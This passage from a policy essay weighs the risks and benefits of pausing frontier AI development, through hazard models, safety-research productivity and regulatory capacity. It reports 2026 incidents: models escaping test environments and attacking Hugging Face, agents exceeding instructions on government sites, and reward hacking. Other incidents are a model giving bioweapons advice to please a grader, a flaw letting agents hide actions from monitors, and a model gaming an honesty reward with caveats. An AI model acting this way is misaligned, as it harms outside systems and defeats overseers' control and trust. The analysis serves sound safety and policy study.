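Waiting for a year with the first model adds 0.028 of state hazard, the danger that builds up each month a model exists. The developer then crosses every later level faster, which removes 0.201, or 29 percent of the full-speed path's state hazard. Step hazard, the danger of each advance, stays the same. Cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173, about an eighth. The same proportional cut would lower a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 8.8 percent.

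The overhang makes this pause useful because it lets the developer wait while waiting is fairly safe and then spend less time with dangerous models.

A pause that starts too late has no benefit. By month 12.8, state hazard has risen to about 0.022 a month, almost ten times its starting value, and a year of waiting adds as much hazard as the catch-up saves. Any later pause makes catastrophe more likely, and one that starts in month 15 raises the chance to about 83 percent.

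A constant slowdown does worse than an early pause. Gan considers a company that may use only 7.7 percent of its compute for capability research, instead of 50 percent. Its research is about 2.5 times slower for the same total compute, and the takeoff period lasts 30 months. The company spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. The increase is 16.8 percentage points under a rule that lets companies automate research only with models that are 21 months old. Such a rule slows research most when the frontier is moving fastest, near the end of the takeoff, when state hazard is highest.

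The direction of these effects is more robust than their size. If the takeoff period would last 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the early pause lowers the risk by 2.3 points, the slowdown raises it by 1.7, and a one-year pause helps if it starts before month 30. The size also depends on Gan's assumption that half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard. If the share is a quarter, the 4.7-point gain shrinks to about 2.3.

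Changing one of Gan's assumptions can make even an early pause increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes that models become more dangerous as they become more capable, so a month saved late lowers the risk more than a month added early raises it. If every model carried the same state hazard, only the total time would matter. The pause lengthens that total by 5.2 months, so the chance of catastrophe would rise to almost 80 percent.

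### When danger rises faster than speed

All these figures also depend on the assumption that monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, which makes the total hazard the same at any pace. If hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, catch-up adds hazard that the figures don't include.

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, worked out the condition for dangerous technologies in general. Suppose that the monthly hazard from making advances is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. The time needed for a given stretch of progress is inversely proportional to speed, so the total hazard over that stretch is proportional to

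speed^(ζ − 1).

With ζ = 1, as in Gan's scenario, the speed of progress doesn't change the total hazard. Faster progress lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. With ζ = 2, for example, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard and doubles the total.

The result of Gan's scenario depends heavily on this exponent. The table holds the full-speed risk at 75 percent and assumes that nobody learns anything.

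| Effect of doubled speed on monthly step hazard | Full speed | 12-month pause at the start, then catch-up | Constant slowdown to 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (ζ = 0.5) | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| 2 times (ζ = 1) | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 times (ζ = 2) | 75% | 78% | 77% |
| 8 times (ζ = 3) | 75% | 85% | 73% |

The early pause stops helping when doubling the speed multiplies the monthly step hazard by about 3.1, so a mild penalty for speed isn't enough to make the overhang harmful in this scenario. With the fourfold penalty, the result here is 78 percent. The catch-up example in the first section gave 83 percent because it assumed double speed to the end, while here growth in compute gives a smaller boost in the late stages.

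In the row with the fourfold penalty, both the pause and the slowdown are worse than full speed. Going slower adds state hazard, and going faster adds step hazard. In Gan's scenario the two hazards are equal at full speed, so full speed is the safest pace at every level. With the eightfold penalty, the safest pace is about four fifths of full speed. Gan chose the equal split for illustration, so this doesn't show that real companies are moving at the safest pace.

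In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if existing technology is already dangerous, the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes them as adding that a steep penalty for speed can keep that rate finite. The newsletter goes much further and concludes that risk is "outrun" and that slowing down doesn't reduce it. That doesn't follow from the theory. In the 2024 version, faster progress has an ambiguous effect when the danger comes from making advances, and stopping permanently is safest if existing technology poses no danger.

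The formula also fails for sudden jumps. With ζ above 1, any instantaneous jump is infinitely dangerous, however small. With ζ = 1, an instantaneous jump across the whole capability range carries no more step hazard than gradual progress and avoids the state hazard of every level in between. Neither result seems believable, so the table is a guide only to moderate changes in speed like those in Gan's catch-up.

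### Reasons to expect a steep penalty

Neither Gan nor Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate the exponent from data, so the case for a steep penalty has to rest on how people keep technology safe. Developers find many faults by studying a model too weak to do serious harm, and can correct those faults before building a stronger one. This works best when each model is only a little more capable than the last. After a pause, a company with a large stock of chips might make a few big advances instead of many small ones, and would have fewer intermediate models to learn from.

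If a large training run takes three and a half months, a company that does one at a time can fit about five into the 18 months of the full-speed path, but only three into the 11.2 months left after a year's pause. Each new model would then cover about a third of the capability range instead of a fifth. A fault that would have appeared in a fairly weak model might first appear in one that can already hide it or act on it.

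Testing could also fall behind. Suppose testers can just keep up with the full-speed path, and at each capability level they examine no more per month after a pause than they would have without one. Half of the advances would then go untested when development resumes, and about a quarter at the end. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause in which nobody learns anything would then add risk if an untested advance is more than 1.9 times as dangerous as a tested one, which is not a high threshold. If it is three times as dangerous, the chance of catastrophe rises to 80 percent. Testers could avoid this shortfall by recruiting and training more people during the pause.

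The rest of society also needs time to adapt. Carlsmith lists as a possible harm of restraint that an overhang could hurt a civilization that hasn't adapted to the progress stored up in it. Some adaptation, such as replacing insecure software, needs only time, and a pause helps with it because the most capable models arrive five months later than they otherwise would. Other adaptation needs experience with the models. For example, a bank can't train its staff to recognize a new kind of AI-assisted fraud before anyone has seen it. After the pause, people have 11 months to adapt in this second way to changes that would otherwise have taken 18.

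Some protection, however, makes fast progress relatively safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for signs of a pandemic, which reduces the danger from many biological experiments at once, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI has both kinds of protection. Better security at a power company helps against several generations of models, but testers have to examine each new model separately. The more safety depends on that separate work, the more danger speed is likely to add.

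Governments might also respond to faster progress by imposing stricter rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this makes acceleration less dangerous once society has begun to give up some consumption for safety. A brief acceleration then adds risk only if

ζ > 1 + β/(γ − 1),

where β is how strongly the hazard responds to restrictions and γ, which is above 1, is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If both are 2, the threshold rises from 1 to 3. They caution that their formula exaggerates the advantage of protection that covers many technologies at once, and that the result assumes the best possible policy. After a pause on AI, a government would have to tighten its rules within months, while companies with idle chips were pressing to use them.

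These points make it more likely than not that faster progress adds risk, at least for models that need separate testing. They don't establish that the added risk outweighs the benefit of crossing the dangerous levels quickly. That benefit is uncertain too, because it depends on whether the danger from existing models grows as Gan assumes.

### Exits that limit catch-up

The speed of progress after a pause is partly a choice. A government that can enforce a pause can also limit how quickly developers resume, as long as it keeps its authority after the pause ends.

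Gan shows how a limit on compute could cancel the extra speed. Compute quadruples during a 12-month pause, so a company that used half of its compute for capability research before the pause can do the same amount of research with an eighth of its compute afterwards. If it keeps to that share, it follows the full-speed path exactly 12 months late and can use the rest of its compute for customers or safety research. A government could also choose a looser limit. The table shows three ways to exit the same pause, again assuming that nobody learns anything.

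| Share of compute for capability research after the pause | Takeoff period ends | Speed relative to the full-speed path, from start to end | Risk if doubled speed doubles monthly step hazard | Risk if it quadruples it | Risk if it multiplies it by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Month 23.2 | 2.0 to 1.35 times | 70% | 78% | 85% |
| 25% | Month 26.4 | 1.4 to 1.15 times | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| 12.5% | Month 30.0 | The same | 76% | 76% | 76% |

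The strictest limit gives up the benefit of crossing dangerous levels faster, but it keeps the risk added by a pause without learning below one percentage point, however much speed raises the hazard. It is the safest of the three exits if doubling the speed multiplies the monthly step hazard by more than about 3.6. If the multiplier is smaller, a pause without learning is safer when developers catch up at least partly.

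The right limit would be lower if methods also improved during the pause. If a year of research tripled what each chip can do, effective compute would have grown twelvefold, and the company would need only about 4 percent of its chips to match its old pace. Carlsmith likewise proposes tightening compute limits as methods improve. A regulator would need a good estimate of that improvement, which companies have reason to keep secret. It would also have to distinguish capability research from safety research, which Gan acknowledges is harder than distinguishing training from serving customers.

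A regulator could instead make each advance depend on a safety review. Carlsmith would rather have restraint that continues at every new level of capability, and he warns against picturing a single pause after which the race goes on as before. Such restraint would resemble the policies in which companies promise to meet safety standards before they train stronger models. A company would give an outside body evidence that its next step is safe, and that body could approve the step or ask for more work. The pace would then depend on how fast companies produce convincing evidence and how fast reviewers can check it, rather than on a large stock of chips.

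This addresses the problem of too few intermediate models, because the reviewers could require several modest advances where a company would prefer one large one. It could also give testers time to catch up. But a slow review adds risk when the current model is already dangerous, and the reviews with the most to examine would come when waiting is most dangerous. Near the end of Gan's full-speed path, state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so a two-month review there would by itself carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe unless safety research had made the model less dangerous first.

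Carlsmith expects approval to be fairly workable within one country, where regulators already certify aircraft without building them. It is harder between rival countries, because reviewers may need to see a company's most valuable methods to judge whether its next model is safe, and a government would fear that foreign reviewers might pass them on. The leading country could share those methods openly and give up part of its lead, or the parties could agree on a halt with no procedure for lifting it. Such a halt would avoid the leaks, but if it ended suddenly, nothing would slow the catch-up.

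## Does safety research advance while capabilities stand still?

Most calculations so far assume that nobody learns anything during a pause, and on that assumption its benefit is modest at best. Supporters of a pause expect researchers to use the time to make later models safer. In Gan's scenario, an early pause lowers the total risk even if they learn very little. Whether they would learn even that much depends on what safety research lacks. It might lack stronger models to study, time to study the present ones, or a theory nobody has worked out yet.

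### Do researchers need stronger models?

The argument that a pause would hold back safety research comes from a 2023 debate on the EA Forum. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment depends on feedback. Researchers watch how a model behaves, work out what went wrong and correct it. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

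As evidence, Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which the essay treats as an earlier "pause". Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory and ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks hardly any of it helped. But the field also had far fewer people and much less money then, which could explain the slow progress just as well.

Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023, and compares studying alignment risks in that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. *We're not ready*, another 2023 essay, said researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from that year's models.

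The events of 2026 mostly support Amodei. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment to attack Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Researchers could not have found a fault like that by studying GPT-4, and they still do not fully understand such faults. A month after Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company still could not tell to what extent the models had realized they were on the real internet.

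The supply of problems to study is limited, however. Carlsmith expects a pause to bring its largest gains first, because researchers would start with the easiest problems. Once they had learned most of what they could from present models, Belrose's objection would apply again, with a newer model in place of GPT-4. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause of twenty years than against one of a year or two.

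### Is theory the missing part?

Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both quoted in Belrose's essay, see a problem that more time with current models would not solve. A model too weak to take over cannot show researchers what it would do if it were strong enough, so they would need an understanding they could trust before the first real test. Soares compares safe AI to a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the danger lies in the first attempt at which a mistake would be fatal.

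Nobody knows how long such a theory would take. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, defended a full stop in the 2023 debate, and the wiki page *Nora Belrose* says such a stop could conceivably provide a few decades. According to Carlsmith, someone who expects alignment research on today's kind of AI to fail, or fears it will produce capability breakthroughs, might not want researchers to do any of it during the halt. Researchers could instead work on enhancing human intelligence, so that more able people could take up the problem later.

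Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, because many groups could build AI, new political leaders might abandon the agreement, and algorithmic research is hard to police. He therefore thinks that the main purpose of a pause should be alignment research on real AI systems. MIRI's record suggests that theory would be slow to arrive, since according to Belrose the institute has admitted that its earlier efforts failed. Researchers may still need that theory, and if they do and are nowhere near it, a pause of a year or two would achieve little.

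Belrose is much more optimistic about the methods developers already have. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, and Belrose expects training to remove a secret plan because such a plan doesn't help a model earn good ratings from people. This reasoning fails when misbehavior does earn a reward, because training then strengthens the misbehavior, as experiments at Anthropic described below show.

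### People and access to models

A pause can free people for safety work. In April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This work was mainly engineering, which good engineers can pick up quickly. Alignment research probably takes longer to learn, and experienced people can leave. At the time of OpenAI's first halt, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company had recently lost its head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams.

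Safety researchers also need access to models, which a badly designed pause could take away. They could still study current models if the pause banned only the training of stronger ones, but not if it also banned running the current ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. This delayed safety research too, and OpenAI later moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities.

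Some safety experiments also require training. To learn where dangerous behavior comes from, Anthropic trained a strong model on tasks that rewarded cheating. A pause that banned all further training of strong models would ban this kind of experiment.

### Why extra compute helps less and less

Companies and researchers have often proposed a larger share of compute or money for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* recounts that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. By comparison, safety research gets 5 percent of compute on the full-speed path in Gan's scenario.

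Each addition to that share is likely to help less than the one before. Researchers run their most promising experiments first, and many experiments build on earlier results, so they can't all run at once. People also have to interpret the results. Anthropic ran into this limit in the spring of 2026, when its automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks faster than people could judge and fix them, and more chips for the monitors would only have made the queue longer.

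If safety research followed the square-root rule that Gan uses for capability research, raising its share from 5 to 25 percent would make it √5, or about 2.2, times as fast, so it would do a year's work in about 5.4 months. Raising the share another 20 points, to 45 percent, would make it only three times as fast as at 5 percent.

Even so, compute might replace much of the time that a pause would provide. In Gan's scenario, a company moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly in the early months, without delaying any model. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting estimate is lower. The 51 percent matches the first section's result for a year-long pause that halves all later hazard.

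Both results depend on assumptions about safety productivity, or how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard of later models. Gan notes that if much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, extra compute helps relatively little, and slowing capability research helps more because it allows time for that progress. Anthropic's queue of flagged tasks fits this case better, at least for the kind of work that was delaying the company.

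Some safety spending also teaches researchers little about future models. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the monitored models. This monitoring may prevent an accident today, but the company has to keep paying for it as long as those models run.

### Telling safety research from capability research

A pause that exempts safety research requires someone to decide what counts as safety research. Belrose thinks that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model how to answer, made language models better behaved and also much more useful. Fixing faulty training tasks probably has both effects too, because a model that can no longer cheat on a task has to learn how to do it.

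The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research, since companies know far more about their own work and most of it will mix the two. It proposes to avoid this problem by making companies publish their safety research. A company that used its safety allowance for capability research would then pay the full cost of the compute but share the benefits with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published the work. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organizations.

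The rule would start with about 5 percent of compute, little enough that companies could spend it all on capabilities without doing great harm. The government would adjust the details until the work seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, then raise the share to perhaps 25 percent.

Companies would keep their best methods and production code out of any experiment they had to publish, so the results might reveal little about the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It also considers dropping the publication requirement and having auditors check the safety work privately and estimate how much it could improve the company's models.

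Publication removes a company's reason to cheat, but it does not stop honest safety research from advancing capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modeling that using 25 percent of compute for safety advances capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. Under Gan's square-root rule, capability research with 5 percent of compute moves at about 32 percent of the speed it would with 50 percent. Both figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a pause with a generous exception for safety could let the search for better methods continue at almost a third of its normal speed. If companies could not train large models in the meantime, these methods would add to the algorithmic overhang.

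### Can AI systems do the research?

AI systems could ease the shortage of researchers. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) sets the goal of building AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building such a system can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because anyone able to build a safe superintelligence could also build this system. He thinks it is probably much easier, and that these systems could then do the remaining alignment research much faster than people.

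He expects that any AI able to escape human control would also be able to do this research. So for at least a short time before the greatest danger, some company would probably have AI good enough to help. The difficulty would be getting honest, useful work from it and recognizing that work.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating empirical research, such as experiments on how to detect deception, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Conceptual research, which includes questions about systems that nobody can safely test yet, is harder to judge because often the only check is for people to think about the answer. People usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good work. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI, which might cheat to earn a good rating, or sabotage the research if it secretly had its own aims. Carlsmith proposes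 automating the empirical work first and using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. Much of alignment consists of vague tasks that are hard for people to supervise, so AI could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent before the work reaches the problems on which the AI fails.

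The inflated scores in Epoch AI's experiment give some support to these worries. The researchers could discover the inflation because they could measure the task's score again. A safety assessment of a future superintelligence has no such score. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that capability research may always be easier to automate for this reason. Developers can judge whether it is working from revenue and chip production, and they can try again after a failure.

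If that is right, AI will speed up capability research before it gives safety research an equal boost, unless someone holds capability research back. A pause could reserve AI labor for safety and give people time to check what it produces. It could also help with two practical obstacles on Carlsmith's list, the shortage of good alignment research to use as training examples and the tedious work of adapting AI to the task. But the AI systems doing the research would improve little during a pause, which is a reason to wait for better ones before starting it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), would support a pause to ensure that AI can align its successors, but thinks that pausing now would increase the risk of a takeover.

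### What two companies did with their halts

In February 2026, Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quoted Kaplan saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped parts of their training. The table includes two earlier interruptions at Anthropic. In the table, "training tasks" are the simulated jobs that models practice in reinforcement learning.

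| Company and month (2026) | What prompted it | What stopped, and for how long | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | The model Mythos Preview showed signs of cheating in training | The company discarded three days of training | It revised the training tasks and restarted from an earlier copy of the model |
| Anthropic, April | New training tasks arrived faster than staff could vet them | Changes to training tasks, for about a month | It rebuilt the vetting process and flagged over 10 percent of tasks for repair |
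| OpenAI, July to August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its coming Astra model might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run was still on hold on August 18 | It isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring |
| Anthropic, August | Its models took unauthorized actions during outside hacking tests | Higher-risk training tasks, for several weeks; some were still on hold on August 31 | It installed a system that detects and blocks escape attempts |
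| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training of its most capable models, until October 1 | It cut off internet access and had AI agents attack its defenses |

News reports differ on the background to the last halt. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the cause listed in the table, a configuration error that let a research model reach the internet in September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other issues emerged. It resumed five days after the Associated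 Press report.

In that time, OpenAI used its strongest models to test the new defenses. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the attacking agents found, including ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. Reuters reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws before training resumed.

Anthropic's freeze in April is the best evidence here that stopping helps. The company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and it found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The backlog came from the pace of work, so slowing down addressed the cause, and staff could find the faulty tasks without a stronger model.

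Otherwise the halts mainly produced better containment and monitoring. They lasted days or weeks, covered only part of each company's work, and produced no measurement of how much the hazard had fallen. The main source for what changed is the companies' own accounts, though outsiders have checked some of it. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

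*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the first halts but thought serious preventive controls were still missing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by Axios, argued that companies need enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however many weeks that takes. By her test, a two-week halt could be long enough to repair software but far too short to fix an alignment problem.

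### Which fixes carry over to stronger models?

Safety research done during a pause helps later only if it still works on the models that follow. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The most encouraging evidence is about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn its reward during training without doing the task.

Anthropic suspected that such cheating had contributed to the summer's incidents. To test this, it trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations based partly on those incidents, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attacked other systems. In further tests, it tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several public models all misbehaved less.

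This is useful to know during a pause because it points to a cause developers can work on. They can remove the faulty tasks, and Anthropic also found that training aimed at alignment can substantially reduce cheating. The experiment did not require the company's most capable class of model. But the systems the model attacked were all simulated, and Anthropic warns that cheating is not the only cause of misalignment, or even of these incidents.

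Specific safeguards have held up less well. Only late in training Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, did Anthropic notice that the model tended to cheat. It then built monitoring tools and had to extend them for each new generation of models, but by spring 2026 the tools could no longer keep up. Some corrections created new loopholes. For example, after Anthropic added a reward for honesty, Mythos Preview learned to earn it by adding excessive caveats.

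Identifying a fault did not always lead to a fix either. Anthropic's preliminary investigation attributes the summer's incidents to two weaknesses that the company had already described in reports on earlier models. The models persisted in treating their surroundings as simulated, and they would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

Containment methods will probably become outdated fastest, because stronger models are better at finding holes in them. In July, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. The September breach came after a round of hardening, although it began with a configuration mistake and did not require a new discovery. Stronger models can also help find holes before a model escapes through them, as OpenAI's attacking agents did, so a company would have to repeat such tests with every generation.

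How well safety knowledge carries over matters greatly in Gan's scenario, where three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range. Suppose that developers pause for a year at the start and then resume at their old speed, and that research during the pause halves the hazard of models in the lower half of the range. The chance of catastrophe then depends on what the research does for the stronger models:

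| Effect of the research on hazard in the upper half of the range | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Cuts it by half | 51% |
| Cuts it by a quarter | 62.5% |
| No effect | 71% |

Even in the last case, the risk is lower than the 75 percent without a pause. But if the research stops working halfway up, most of the possible gain is lost, and researchers would have to make up for it while development was under way again and the models were more dangerous.

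## Do laws and oversight bodies catch up when given more time?

A pause would give both governments and researchers more time. Governments could pass laws, hire people who understand the models, and decide who may block a dangerous release. If that work makes later models safer, it lowers the hazard just as safety research does. But governments often wait until something goes wrong before acting, even when they have time.

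### Which tasks need time

Training auditors and learning to measure what a model can do take months or years, however alarmed a government is. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes this problem in a proposal that would make companies submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, for testing before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. The proposal also relies on a private assessment industry that does not yet exist.

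Drafting laws and negotiating agreements takes time, but officials rarely start until something prompts them, which can be an accident or a model with a startling new ability. During a pause, existing models could still cause accidents, but stronger ones would not appear. A pause therefore gives governments more time to act but may also weaken the pressure to start.

### The case that time helps

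In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He worried that even the measures policymakers were starting to take were at least a year behind. He wanted a system like the one for aircraft, in which qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Such a system needs a statute, agreed tests and trained testers.

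Public debate also takes time. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would leave more time to discuss it. Toby Ord goes further in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks nobody should decide to build superintelligence before most of the world has seriously considered it, though he accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash.

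The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes 23 ways for the United States to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Several would strengthen the government itself, for example by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and dividing work clearly among agencies. The institute worries that if serious harm came first, the public would demand action and politicians might respond with a crude measure such as a ban on new data centers. That would slow AI research but also remove compute that could help solve other problems. The institute would rather set thresholds in advance, so that a company whose automated research crossed one would have a reason to move people and chips to safety work or to serving customers.

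Neither Amodei nor the institute asks for a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls one "infeasible and undesirable". Governments could begin all 23 of the institute's measures while development continues, and the institute looked for measures that would be worth having even if the risks turned out to be small. Amodei's and the institute's arguments show that preparation is valuable, but not that governments would prepare more during a pause.

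### How governments could misuse the time

Amodei's June essay also gives a reason to doubt that an early pause would have helped. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. Amodei says the evidence of danger became undeniable with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability threatened banks and critical infrastructure. If development had stopped in 2023, that evidence would not have existed.

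This objection is weaker in late 2026 because policymakers have already seen Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. They might still lose interest during a pause, particularly if several quiet months made the danger seem exaggerated.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Badly designed rules could produce "safety theater", in which companies spend their effort on compliance instead of on reducing risk. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. AI companies might respond to the campaign for a pause by playing down the risks and pushing aside their own safety researchers.

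A short pause could also become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. Bostrom argues that people give far more weight to an immediate danger than to a distant one, so each time the date for resuming arrives, officials postpone it again. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but it is a bigger worry if a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

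Bostrom considers these failures plausible but does not estimate how likely they are, and some can happen without a pause. He warns, for example, that a rule allowing development only when it meets safety standards would need criteria that are hard to specify. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, the Trump administration was already regularly preventing releases of frontier models in August 2026 using criteria it had not specified. More time would help if officials used it to work out those criteria.

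### After the 2023 letter

The companies kept training after the open letter of March 2023, but in July seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. O'Brien and Miller reported that some of these commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

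President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on October 30, 2023. That November, Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models, and the American one later became CAISI. The following July, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that federal agencies had completed every task with a 270-day deadline on schedule. Officials did this work from a fixed list of tasks with a deadline, without a pause in AI development.

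Much of it did not last. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct. The next administration's plan encouraged innovation by removing regulations, although AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* notes that the plan also prioritized evaluating models. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, passed the first binding laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its own legislative proposal, says the California and New York laws require developers to publish how they evaluate catastrophic risks. In August 2026, more than three years after the letter, Congress was still considering its own bills.

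Federal policy then changed quickly in the spring of 2026. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. The timing supports Amodei's view that Mythos did more to move policymakers than three years of warnings. But the department could act quickly partly because officials had set up its testing body in 2023, when the danger was much less visible.

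### Europe's postponed deadlines

The European Union's AI Act is a more direct test of what happens when regulators get extra time. It places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models later. Slow drafting helped here because it gave lawmakers time to address a technology that the original proposal had not covered.

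The final text of the EU AI Act was published in July 2024, and most duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026. Those two years of preparation were not enough. The technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready when the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that in 2026 the EU moved the date back 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and gave some systems until August 2028. The duties stayed the same for all eight categories of high-risk use.

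In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU missed its chance to fix the AI Act. She considers the law's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the authorities more time. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* is slightly more favorable to lawmakers, noting that they also simplified the duties of smaller organizations and banned some harmful uses, including sexual deepfakes made without consent.

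Only four of the 16 extra months had passed by early December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether regulators and companies are using the extension to prepare. The delay also did not apply to the rules closest to frontier AI. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office kept August 2, 2026, as the date for its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The postponement is therefore a warning about how regulators use time in general, but only weak evidence about how they would use a pause on frontier development.

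### Evaluators and auditors in 2026

Some forms of oversight have moved much faster. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his plan for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR employee-like access. This took only a month because METR already had the experts and only one company had to agree.

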